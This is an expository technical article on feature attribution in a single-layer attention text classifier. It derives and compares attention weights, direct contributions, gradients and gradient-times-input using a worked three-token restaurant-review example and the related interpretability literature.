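# Exact and approximate feature attributions for attention classifiers, and what carries over to deep transformers

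## The single-layer attention classifier and what "exact" can mean

Feature attribution assigns each part of a model's input a number for its contribution to the output. For a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative, the parts are the words, and an attribution might give "great" a positive number and "slow" a negative one. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods. Some read the numbers off weights inside the network, some differentiate the output with respect to the input, and others delete words and measure how the output changes. Their results often conflict. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

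It is hard to trace the source of such a conflict in a large network, but when a model is small enough to write on one line, one can derive what each method computes and compare the formulas. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) does this for a text classifier with a single layer of attention, the core operation in the transformer networks behind current language models.

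### From words to a prediction

The classifier's input is a document split into tokens, which can be letters, whole words or fragments of words. BERT, a widely used transformer, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 word fragments. A special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), precedes the text and corresponds to no word in it. The network of Lopardo and colleagues has 256 positions, and filler tokens occupy any that a shorter document leaves empty.

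The network first turns the token at position t into a vector e_t, its embedding. This is the sum of a vector that training has attached to that token and a vector that depends only on the position, so the same word has slightly different embeddings at the start and at the end of a review. Three matrices, also learned in training, then turn each embedding into three further vectors:

- the key, k_t = W_k e_t
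- the query, q_t = W_q e_t
- the value, v_t = W_v e_t

Queries and keys determine how much weight each token receives, and the value is what the token contributes once it has that weight. A full transformer layer uses the query of every token. This classifier uses only the query of [CLS], written q from here on, because the prediction depends only on the vector computed at that position. [CLS] is therefore the read-out token. The attention logit of token t is the scaled dot product

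s_t = q · k_t / √d_att,

where d_att is the length of the key vectors (64 in the experiments, so the divisor is 8). The dot product is large when query and key point in similar directions. A softmax then converts the logits into attention weights:

α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_r exp(s_r).

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions r. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it.

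In slides with the same title, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) print such weights for the sentence "ai in paris is great but the weather is bad". "Great" has weight 0.16 and "bad" has 0.17. The weights printed for the sentence and its [CLS] token add up to 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 presumably falls on the filler positions.

The classifier then uses these weights to average the value vectors, ṽ = Σ α_t v_t. A final linear layer, a single row of learned numbers W_ℓ, maps ṽ to one number, the output f. The classifier labels the review positive if f > 0. These steps make up one attention head. The network has K heads, each with its own key, query and value matrices and its own part of the final layer. The overall output is the average of the K head outputs.

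Practical transformers stack several layers, each of which also has a small feed-forward network (an MLP), a normalisation step that rescales vectors, and a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Lopardo and colleagues leave all of this out. They trained the reduced network on 20,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset and call its performance on this task very good. They also tried residual connections and saw no improvement. The reduced model is thus a working classifier, though for an easy task.

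### One head on one line

Because the final layer is linear, it makes no difference whether one applies it to the average of the value vectors or to each value vector before averaging:

f = W_ℓ Σ α_t v_t = Σ α_t (W_ℓ v_t) = Σ α_t u_t.

Here u_t = W_ℓ v_t is the token score, the number that the final layer computes from token t's value vector. The product α_t u_t is the token's direct contribution. We can now describe each token with just two numbers, its logit s_t and its score u_t.

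Both u_t and s_t depend only on the token itself and its position. The value vector behind u_t comes from the token's own embedding. The query q behind s_t is identical for every document, because [CLS] is always the same token in the same place. The rest of the text affects token t only through the denominator of the softmax, so every interaction between words comes from that division. This property fails in a stack of layers, because the query at the last layer depends on the text. It also fails in classifiers of the GPT-2 type, even with a single layer, because they use the last token of the document as the read-out token.

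In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) propose the same expression as a simplified stand-in for full-size transformers, with one "value" and one "importance" per token in place of u_t and s_t. They also note that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. A logit therefore has meaning only relative to the other logits, whereas a token score can be interpreted on its own, as the output for a document that consists of that token alone.

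Since f is a weighted average of token scores, it always lies between the smallest and largest token score in the document. If we ignore position and filler, the review "great great great" therefore produces exactly the same output as "great", whereas a model that adds up points for each word would give the two reviews different outputs.

With several heads, the output still splits into one term per token, which is the average over heads of that token's direct contributions. But a single weight and score cannot, in general, replace the token's K pairs of weights and scores. Suppose two heads give a token the weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the scores 1 and −1. Its contribution is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3, while the average weight times the average score is 0.5 × 0 = 0.

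### A three-token example

A review of three tokens, "great", "food" and "slow", is enough to show how the attribution methods differ. The numbers below are invented for easy arithmetic. The example has one head, no filler tokens and no term for [CLS] itself. It also ignores position, so deleting one token doesn't change the logits or scores of the others.

| Token | exp(s_t) | Weight α_t | Score u_t | Direct contribution α_t u_t |
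|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| food | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| slow | 2 | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |

The exponentials sum to 10, so the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The output is f = 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.4, a mildly positive review. "Food" is the interesting token because it gets 30% of the attention but has a score of zero. The following sections apply each method to these three tokens.

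### Four senses of "exact"

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a vector with one number per input feature, relative to a baseline input. They need the baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The baseline can be a black image for images, and they suggest zero embeddings for text.

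Authors who call an attribution exact may have any of four properties in mind:

- (a) Exact as a sum: the scores add up to the model's output, or to its difference from the output at a stated baseline.
- (b) Exact as an effect: a token's score equals the change in output that a stated intervention on that token produces.
- (c) Exact as a formula: a closed expression gives the number that a method returns, without sampling or approximation.
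- (d) Exact as a surrogate: a simple model built from the scores reproduces the classifier's output on every reduced input, meaning every document that one can get by deleting tokens.

The distinction hardly matters for an additive model, whose output is an offset plus one fixed number for each token present. These numbers can be read directly from the model, and they add up to the output minus the offset. Each one equals the effect of deleting its token, and together with the offset they give the model's output on every reduced input. With attention, one set of numbers no longer has all these properties, because the softmax divides by a sum over all the tokens.

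**Sums.** The first property is usually called completeness. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that it is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". The direct contributions in the example have it, since 1.0 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. So does the absurd attribution that gives "food" 0.4 and the other two tokens nothing. Completeness provides only one equation for the T unknown attributions in a document of T tokens, so Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a sanity check that the accounting is "somewhat comprehensive" and use further axioms to single out a method.

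Attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) and apply integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. From the baseline (0, 0), each variable receives ½. From (1, 0), the first variable receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both attributions are complete and correct, but each decomposes the change in output from a different baseline. For the same reason, *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) requires a consistent reference output for comparing such scores across inputs.

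The recent literature still uses "exact" in this sense. The subtitle of *IG-Lens* (2026), for example, describes "exact additive probability attribution" across transformer layers. The method applies integrated gradients to the step from one layer's vector to the next, so the intermediate terms cancel and the layer scores sum exactly to the total change in the predicted probability. These scores assign credit to layers but don't show how much each input token contributed.

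Deleting "food" leaves "great" and "slow" with weights 5/7 and 2/7, and the output rises from 0.4 to 4/7, about 0.57. The leave-one-out effect of "food", the output on the full input minus the output without the token, is therefore about −0.17, while its direct contribution is 0. The word has a neutral score, but it takes weight from the other two tokens and so pulls their average towards zero. The direct contribution is the exact effect of a different intervention, setting the token's value vector to zero while keeping all three weights fixed. Replacing the word with a placeholder token, as some methods do, would be a third intervention. A score of this kind is right or wrong only with respect to a specified intervention. Ancona and colleagues add that in nonlinear networks the result depends strongly on how many features one removes at a time.

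Lopardo and colleagues claim "exact and approximate expressions" for explanations of their classifier, where "exact" describes the calculation. Their formula for the gradient is exact. Their formula for LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the outputs on documents with randomly removed words, is an approximation for long documents. A formula can be correct even when the method it describes is a poor guide to the prediction. The softmax gives the attention weight α_t exactly, but as attributions, the weights in the example sum to 1 instead of 0.4, and "slow" gets a positive number although it counts against the restaurant. Since Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), researchers have disputed whether attention weights track effects on the output at all.

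A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one, and its coefficients serve as the explanation. Sarpong and Commey write the standard form as an offset plus one coefficient for each token that is present. Leemann and colleagues use the term fidelity for how closely a surrogate follows the model when the input is perturbed. No additive surrogate can follow the three-token example exactly. Adding "great" to "food" raises the output by 1.25, from 0 to 1.25, while adding it to "food" and "slow" raises the output by 1.6, from −1.2 to 0.4, and one coefficient cannot equal both gains. A surrogate that keeps s_t and u_t for each token trivially matches the head on every reduced input that still contains a token, since it has the same form. For the empty document, the expression becomes 0/0. The trained classifier avoids this because its filler positions then receive the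 attention weight, but any method that starts from an empty document needs some such convention.

Ancona and colleagues define a property, Sensitivity-n, that connects three of the four senses. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output from removing the whole set. When n = 1, each score equals the effect of removing that feature alone, which is exactness as an effect. When n is the number of features, the property is completeness. If it holds for every n, the additive surrogate is exact. None of the attribution methods they compare satisfies it for every n when the network is nonlinear.

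## Attention weights as contributions

The direct contributions α_t u_t have an exact sum and, unlike other complete attributions, are the actual terms that the classifier adds. An attention map shows only the weight α_t from each product, and many readers take it to show what the prediction depends on. They are right if the weights equal the direct contributions, perhaps after rescaling.

### One head

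The weights sum to 1 and the contributions sum to f, so the most one can ask for is proportionality. Suppose that some constant c satisfies α_t u_t = c α_t for every token. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, so one can divide by α_t and get u_t = c for every token. The output is then

f = Σ α_t u_t = c Σ α_t = c.

Attention weights are therefore proportional to the direct contributions only if all tokens have the same score c, and then the output is c whatever the weights are. A classifier could not work this way on every document. [CLS] has the same position and score in every document, so c would always be the same and all reviews would get the same output.

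Approximate proportionality has the same drawback. If all token scores lie within ε of c, each contribution differs from c α_t by at most ε α_t, so the weights are nearly proportional to the contributions when ε is small. But the output is a weighted average of the scores, so it lies within ε of c whatever the weights are. The closer the weights are to being proportional to the contributions, the less they can influence the output.

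Multiplying the weights by f makes them complete but no more informative. In the three-token example, the products are 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to f = 0.4, but "slow" still counts in favour of the restaurant.

The weights are more informative when every score is either c or −c, for some positive c. Each contribution is then c α_t or −c α_t, so its weight gives its size exactly, up to the common factor c. If A is the total attention on tokens with positive scores, the output is f = c(2A − 1), which now depends strongly on attention. The weights don't give the sign of a contribution, since reversing the sign of every score would change a review's classification from positive to negative but leave the weights unchanged.

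In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the missing sign misleads in practice. For each input, they removed the token or image region with the largest explanation score in absolute value and compared the model's confidence in its original prediction before and after. A positive score counts as a violation if the confidence rises. They averaged over three ways of removal: deleting the token, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a placeholder. Raw attention weights produced violations in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on the AgNews topic-classification data and 40% on VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images.

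They then multiplied each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and the failure rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. The formula for one head may explain the improvement. If the weights are treated as independent variables, the derivative of Σ α_t u_t with respect to α_t is u_t, so the product is the direct contribution. The models of Liu and colleagues are more complicated, so the identity does not carry over exactly, but the gradient still supplies information that the weights lack. Keeping only the gradient's sign gave failure rates of 16%, 18% and 27%. Keeping only its absolute value gave 15%, 7% and 25%, presumably because tokens with large weights and tiny scores no longer rank first. The test examines only the top-ranked token. In the three-token example that token is "great", and deleting it lowers the output from 0.4 to −1.2, so the attention weights pass although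 they have the wrong sign for "slow".

A token with a score of zero contributes nothing, whatever its weight. Lopardo and colleagues say that the influence of α_t disappears in this case. That is true only if the other weights stay fixed, because a token with a score of zero still takes weight away from the other tokens, as "food" does.

| Token | Weight α_t | Direct contribution | Rank by weight | Rank by size of contribution |
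|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| food | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| slow | 0.2 | −0.6 | 3 | 2 |

Ranking tokens by attention weight places "food" above "slow", which is the wrong order of importance. The same ranking happens to be correct as an order from the most positive to the most negative contribution, but the weights do not show where the sign changes. The ranking by size would be correct if tokens with larger weights also had scores at least as large in absolute value. The architecture does not guarantee this, because the attention logit comes from the key matrix and the score comes from the value matrix and the final layer, which have separate parameters from the key matrix.

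### Several heads

With K heads, a token's contribution is an average of K products, but an attention map shows a single number per token, usually the mean or the maximum of its K weights. Lopardo and colleagues show a review for which both the mean and the maximum rank "popular" as the most important word, while the gradient-based methods and LIME do not.

The mean of products differs from the product of means by a covariance:

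mean(α_t u_t) = mean(α_t) × mean(u_t) + cov(α_t, u_t),

where the means and the covariance run over the heads. For the earlier two-head token, with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and scores 1 and −1, the covariance supplies the entire contribution of 0.3. This is what one would expect of heads that specialise, each giving high weight to the tokens it has a use for. The mean weight also treats all heads alike, so a head whose part of the final layer is close to zero counts as much as the head that decides the prediction.

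The condition for exactness is slightly weaker than with one head. The mean weight is proportional to the contribution if every token has the same average score c, where each head's score is weighted by its attention to that token. Suppose the token above shares a document with a second one that has weights 0.2 and 0.8 and scores −1 and 1. Each token has a mean weight of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.3, so the mean attention is proportional to the contributions, with c = 0.6. Attention does affect the output here, since equal weights in both heads would give 0 instead of 0.6. But the proportionality depends on a coincidence in this document's numbers, and a different document would break it.

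The tokens' maximum weights across heads need not sum to 1. In the document just described, both tokens have a maximum of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Taking the maximum keeps only one head per token, and the token's score in that head may be zero. It can also reverse the order given by the mean. A token with weights 0.5 and 0.1 has a lower mean but a higher maximum than a token with weights 0.4 and 0.4. The mean and the maximum are never negative, so they don't show whether a token's contribution is positive or negative. The same is true of attention rollout, which combines the raw weights of successive layers.

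### The length of the value vector

Because attention outputs a weighted sum of transformed vectors, a token's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score each token by the length (Euclidean norm) of its weighted vector instead of by its weight. A token with a large weight but a vector close to zero then gets a low score.

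They applied this to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. The lengths of the transformed vectors varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 22% of the mean in an average head. More importantly, for certain tokens the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. BERT gives large weights to [SEP], a marker that separates two passages of text, and to full stops and commas. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled and the weighted vectors were small. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06).

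Vector lengths also did better than attention weights on word alignment, a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to predict which source and translated words correspond. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with vector lengths. An ordinary word-alignment program reached 28.4, and a stronger one 21.0.

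In the classifier, what counts at the end is one number, u_t = W_ℓ v_t, and a vector's length says little about its component along W_ℓ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|α_t u_t| ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖ × ‖α_t v_t‖,

so the length puts a ceiling on the size of the contribution. A short weighted vector guarantees a small contribution, which means that the finding about [SEP] would hold for any read-out of ordinary size. A long one guarantees nothing. To see this in the three-token example, let W_ℓ = (1, 0) and give the tokens two-dimensional value vectors: (2, 0) for "great", (0, 4) for "food" and (−3, 0) for "slow". The scores are still 2, 0 and −3. The weighted lengths are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.6, so "food" comes out as the most important word, although the final layer discards its vector entirely.

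Applying the final layer before taking the length fixes this. The length of a single number is its absolute value, so the measure becomes |α_t u_t|, which is 1.0, 0 and 0.6 here. These values have the right sizes and ranking but lack the sign. The inner layers of BERT have no such scalar read-out, so the length of the vector is a more natural choice there. Liu and colleagues tested attention weighted by vector length, and it shared last place with raw attention, with violations in about 40% of cases for two of the visual question-answering models.

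With several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add the weighted vectors over heads before taking the length, so that vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the network. For the token with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and scores 1 and −1, adding first gives the correct 0.3, while taking absolute values first gives 0.5.

### Different weights, same output

A more basic doubt is whether a head's output uniquely determines its attention weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call the weights identifiable if it does, and they prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for long texts it does not.

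A head's output is a weighted average of T value vectors v_t, each with d_v entries. Adding δ_t to each weight leaves the output unchanged if Σ δ_t v_t = 0, and the new weights still sum to 1 if Σ δ_t = 0. These conditions give d_v + 1 linear equations in T unknowns, so a nonzero solution δ exists whenever T > d_v + 1. Softmax weights are strictly positive, so they stay positive when a small enough multiple of δ is added. BERT's heads have 64-dimensional value vectors, so in a text of 128 tokens the weights can move in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output.

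For a scalar read-out, the argument needs only three tokens. The output depends only on Σ α_t u_t, so the changes δ_t must satisfy just two equations, Σ δ_t u_t = 0 and Σ δ_t = 0. In the example, the solutions are the multiples of (3, −5, 2). The weights 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30 give 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4, and the weights 0.23, 0.75 and 0.02 also give 0.4. The share of attention on "food" can be anything between 0 and 0.8 without changing the output.

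A trained classifier computes definite attention weights from the query and the keys, but the output and the token scores alone do not determine them. Another network with the same token scores could also output 0.4 using the weights 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, which would make the direct contributions 1.3, 0 and −0.9. The direct contributions therefore describe how this network arrived at 0.4.

The freedom also exists only for one input at a time. Suppose a second network's logits produce weights of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30 on the full review. On "great food" it would give the two words weights of 13/14 and 1/14 and output about 1.86, where the original outputs 1.25. The two networks can therefore differ on reduced inputs even though they give the same output on the full review. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace altered the weights on fixed inputs, without this check on reduced inputs.

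Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. They point out that alternative weights only count if a head could produce them from queries and keys. The matrix of logits is a product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so its rank is at most the length of the key vectors. The proof of Brunner and colleagues ignores this limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, though still not unique in general. As remedies, they propose shorter keys, or longer value vectors with the head outputs added instead of concatenated. These changes did not harm performance on ten text-classification datasets. The objection has little force for the classifier here, because the prediction uses only the [CLS] row of the attention matrix, and a single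 row never exceeds the rank limit.

Brunner and colleagues also propose a correction, effective attention, which subtracts from the weights the component that has no influence on the head's output. On BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverge as texts get longer. With effective attention, the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappears, which agrees with the result from vector lengths. Effective weights can be negative because the subtraction does not keep them a probability distribution.

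The repair fails on a scalar read-out. Removing the part of the attention weights that has no influence on Σ α_t u_t leaves a multiple of the score vector, f u_t / Σ u_r². In the example, this is 0.4/13 times (2, 0, −3), or about 0.06, 0 and −0.09. "Food" correctly gets zero, but the result depends on the attention weights only through f, so any two attention patterns with the same output have the same effective attention. Multiplying by the scores gives contributions of 0.12, 0 and 0.28, which makes "slow" the main reason for a positive review. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, which is again a probability distribution. Its weights cannot be negative, so they cannot show the sign of a contribution.

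### When training makes attention select informative tokens

Training may still tend to put large weights on the tokens that matter. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, prove that it can for an artificial kind of document. Each document has L tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers. In positive documents only, R randomly chosen tokens also contain a fixed signal θξ, where ξ is a unit vector and θ is the signal's strength. The classifier has to find the signal even though its position changes from document to document.

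Their classifier has the one-head form, with an added offset b. A token with vector X_t has logit s_t = β q·X_t, where β is a fixed scale, and score u_t = w·X_t. The token vector serves as both key and value, and training adjusts q, w and b.

Attention helps because of the exponential in the softmax. Averaging all tokens equally shrinks the signal to θR/L but the noise along ξ only to 1/√L, so θ has to grow like √L for reliable classification. Barnfield and colleagues show that a linear classifier with separate weights for each position has the same requirement. With a query along ξ, a signal token's weight is multiplied by exp(βθ‖q‖), which can outweigh L noise tokens once θ grows like log L. With L = 10, one signal token, θ = 5, q = ξ and β = 1, that token would get roughly 90% of the attention, compared with 10% under averaging.

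The training procedure has few steps, which is what makes an exact analysis possible. All parameters start at zero. The first gradient step changes w and b but leaves q at zero, because attention cannot affect the output while all token scores are zero. The second step changes q. At that point, the gradient of the output with respect to q is

(β/L) Σ (u_t − ū) X_t,

where ū is the average score in the document. Positive documents therefore move the query towards tokens with above-average scores, and negative documents move it away from them. Afterwards, Barnfield and colleagues freeze q and fit w and b fully on fresh documents.

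As the dimension d and the number of training documents grow in proportion, the cosine of the angle between q and ξ after the two steps converges to a fixed number, for which there is a formula. As the number of documents per dimension increases, the absolute value of this limit approaches 1, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to this ratio. Simulations with d = 1,000 match the theory closely. With L = 10 and θ = 5, the trained attention classifier made fewer errors on new documents than either linear classifier.

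The absolute value is needed because the cosine can be negative. The query then points away from the signal, and the softmax lowers the weights of the tokens that carry it. The formula for the sign suggests that this can happen when positive documents are rare, because the many negative ones can dominate the second step. For the logistic loss, a sufficiently large learning rate for b prevents this, because b then absorbs the imbalance between the classes. A query that is only weakly aligned can also leave the classifier with a higher error than the linear classifiers.

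These theorems describe the direction of the query and the error rate of the classifier, but not the contribution of a single token, which also depends on w. In the ideal case where q and w both point along ξ, the logit is a positive multiple of the score, s_t = κ u_t, and the contribution is proportional to u_t exp(κ u_t). This increases with u_t as long as u_t is above −1/κ, so in this range attention ranks tokens correctly from the most positive contribution to the most negative, as it does for "great", "food" and "slow". However, attention still gives positive weights to tokens with negative scores, and its weights differ less in size than the contributions, which have the additional factor u_t.

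Trained classifiers fall short of this ideal. With a finite number of documents per dimension, the fitted w also has components outside the signal direction, which add noise to the token scores that the attention weights don't reflect. In addition, the weights sum to 1 even in a negative document, where no token contains the signal, so the largest weight goes to a token whose noise happens to resemble the query.

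## Gradients and gradient times input

The direct contributions α_t u_t split up the output with the attention weights held fixed. But changing a word also changes its own weight and those of the other words, and a gradient includes this effect. The gradient of f with respect to the embedding e_t is a vector with one entry per embedding coordinate (128 in the network of Lopardo and colleagues). Each entry is the rate at which the output changes with that coordinate. Lopardo and colleagues derive a closed formula for this gradient in their Theorem 4.1. The derivation takes only a few lines using logits and token scores.

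### Two routes from a word to the output

A change in e_t reaches f = Σ α_r u_r by two routes. It changes the token's value vector and so its score u_t, and it changes the token's key and so its logit s_t, which affects every weight in the document. By the chain rule,

∇f = α_t ∇u_t + (∂f/∂s_t) ∇s_t.

Both u_t = W_ℓ W_v e_t and s_t = q · W_k e_t / √d_att are linear in e_t, so their gradients are constant vectors,

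a = W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ and b = W_kᵀ q / √d_att,

which are the same for every token. What remains is the effect of the logit. When s_t rises, the softmax raises α_t at the rate α_t(1 − α_t) and lowers each other weight α_r at the rate α_r α_t. Multiplying these rates by the token scores and adding them up gives

∂f/∂s_t = α_t u_t − α_t Σ α_r u_r = α_t (u_t − f).

A higher logit therefore raises the output if the token's score is above the current output and lowers it if the score is below. In the three-token example, the derivatives are 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for "great", 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12 for "food" and 0.2 × (−3.4) = −0.68 for "slow". The derivatives always sum to zero because raising all logits equally does not change the output.

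Theorem 4.1, for one head and in this notation, is

∇f = α_t a + α_t (u_t − f) b.

With K heads, the gradient is the average of K such expressions. One line of the printed proof wrongly gives the gradient of α_t as a difference that equals zero because the weights sum to 1. The next line uses the correct factor α_t − α_t², so the error does not affect the theorem.

The proof also treats the query q as a constant. This is correct for every word of the review, because q comes from the [CLS] embedding alone, but not for [CLS] itself, which the theorem also covers. Changing the [CLS] embedding changes the query and therefore every logit, so its gradient has a third term, W_qᵀ Σ α_r (u_r − f) k_r / √d_att. In a deeper network, every token's gradient would need such a term.

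The logit route has a weakness that Edin, Christensen and colleagues describe in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). They write the derivative as a sum over pairs, which here becomes

∂f/∂s_t = α_t Σ α_r (u_t − u_r).

If all the tokens with large weights have similar scores, the terms in this sum with large weights are close to zero. Suppose two words have weights of almost 0.5 and a score of 1 each, and a third word has almost no weight and a score of 0. Lowering the logit of either of the first two words moves its weight to the other, and the output hardly changes. Lowering both would shift weight to the third word and reduce the output. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to one logit at a time, so it is close to zero for both. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and report that it occurs in all the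 language models they tested.

### Reducing the gradient to one number

To serve as an attribution, the gradient has to be reduced to a single number. Common choices are the mean of its entries, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) and its Euclidean length (the L2 norm). Unlike the mean, the two norms are never negative, so they lose the sign.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, how strongly the output reacts to a change in the input, from saliency, the effect a word has on the prediction. They count gradients as measures of sensitivity. They argue that developers who want to know which words mattered should use saliency methods instead of attention weights, because saliency methods follow the whole computation from input to output.

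This advantage can be small for the norms of the gradient. If a token's score is close to f, the second term of the theorem is negligible and the gradient is α_t a. Because the vector a is the same for every token, the mean and both norms are then the attention weight times a constant. Lopardo and colleagues consider this case and point out that a negative entry in a can turn a positive weight into a negative explanation. But it would do so for every such token in the document, so the sign would not separate favourable words from unfavourable ones.

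The summaries also depend on how the network stores its embeddings. If each embedding in the example has just two coordinates, the token's score and its logit, then a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), and the gradient is α_t (1, u_t − f).

| Token | Gradient | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (0.50, 0.80) | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| food | (0.30, −0.12) | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| slow | (0.20, −0.68) | −0.24 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

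These results depend on how the network stores the logit. If it stores the negative of the logit in the second coordinate, and the key matrix reverses the sign again, the classifier's output is unchanged for every text. But the means become −0.15, 0.21 and 0.44, so "slow" appears to be the most favourable word. The L1 norms stay the same under this sign change, but they depend on scale. If the second coordinate holds ten times the logit, they become 0.58, 0.31 and 0.27, and "food" ranks above "slow", as it does by attention weight.

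Lopardo and colleagues remark that the gradient is, "at the first order approximation", linear in α, and use this to explain why studies find some correlation between gradients and attention weights. But f also depends on the weights, so the second term of the gradient, α_t u_t b − α_t (Σ α_r u_r) b, contains products of two weights. The gradient is linear in the weights only if f is treated as a constant or the second term is negligible.

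Within one document, f is the same for all tokens, so the gradient is α_t times the vector a + (u_t − f) b. This vector depends on the token's score, so the gradient need not rank tokens as attention does. Lopardo and colleagues also conclude that average attention is correlated with the mean and the L1 norm of the gradient but not with the L2 norm. Their formula does not explain this difference, since with one head each norm of the gradient is α_t times the same norm of that vector. The formula also does not determine the sign of the correlation with the mean, which depends on the entries of a and b.

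### Gradient times input

Gradient times input takes the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding. Since a · e_t = u_t and b · e_t = s_t, the theorem gives

(gradient × input)_t = α_t u_t + α_t s_t (u_t − f).

The first term is the direct contribution. The second is the derivative with respect to the logit, multiplied by the logit. This expansion assumes, as Lopardo and colleagues do, that the key and value maps have no bias vectors. Their paper defines gradient times input but does not give the expansion. A linear change of the embedding coordinates, such as reversing a sign or changing the scale, does not affect the result.

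Adding the scores over all tokens gives

Σ (gradient × input)_t = f + Σ α_t s_t u_t − f Σ α_t s_t = f + Cov_α(s, u),

where Cov_α is the covariance of logits and scores when each token counts in proportion to its attention weight. Gradient times input is therefore complete only if this covariance is zero. That would be unusual in a useful classifier, because attention helps precisely when logits and scores are related. If the high-logit tokens tend to have high scores, the sum is too large. If they tend to have low scores, as one would expect in a clearly negative review, it is too small.

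For the three-token example, the logits are ln 5 ≈ 1.61, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The values below come from the formula, not from a published experiment, and the sums use unrounded numbers.

| Token | Direct contribution | Logit term | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 1.29 | 2.29 |
| food | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| slow | −0.60 | −0.47 | −1.07 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

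The scores sum to 1.08, but the output is 0.4, and the difference of 0.68 is the covariance. The signs and ranking are still sensible. "Food" receives a small negative score, which has the same sign as the effect of deleting it.

This agreement is luck, because the logit term depends on the absolute size of the logits, while a softmax depends only on their differences. Suppose every embedding gets an extra coordinate that always equals 1, which the value matrix ignores and the key matrix uses to lower every logit by ln 10. The exponentials are now 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 5, 3 and 2, but the attention weights and the output are unchanged on every text. Gradient times input now gives 0.45 to "great", 0.14 to "food" and 0.49 to "slow", so the word that criticizes the service has the largest positive attribution. The sum is still 1.08, since a common shift in the logits doesn't change their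 covariance with the scores. Producing the same shift with a bias vector in the keys would leave the original attributions unchanged. So two networks with the same outputs and attention weights on every text can get very different attributions from this method.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) derives the failure of completeness in a more general setting, where queries come from one token sequence and keys and values from another. The covariance appears twice in the derivation, once from the keys and once from the queries. The paper states the result for centred logits and inputs, but each of the two terms in its appendix equals the covariance without centring. In the classifier here, the query is the [CLS] embedding. Including its gradient-times-input term raises the total to f + 2 Cov_α(s, u), or 1.77 in the example, and the extra 0.68 goes to a token that corresponds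 to no word.

Ali and colleagues also measured the discrepancy in two trained transformers, one for film-review sentiment and one for handwritten digits. For each input, they compared the network's output with the sum of the scores over the input. The two differed widely, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated. Both attention and the normalisation layers break completeness, and Ali and colleagues calculate that the normalisation layers break it more severely.

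### Holding attention fixed

The second term disappears if one treats the attention weights as constants when differentiating. The function Σ α_t u_t is then linear, its gradient with respect to e_t is α_t a, and gradient times input returns exactly α_t u_t. This restores completeness and independence from a common shift in the logits. In code, it takes one extra instruction per attention head to detach the weights so that no gradient passes through them. Ali and colleagues derive this method from a rule for propagating relevance and propose it as a general remedy.

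Fixing the weights does not improve the three summaries of the gradient. All of them are then exactly proportional to attention, whatever the token scores. The attribution depends on the scores only when the gradient is multiplied by the embedding.

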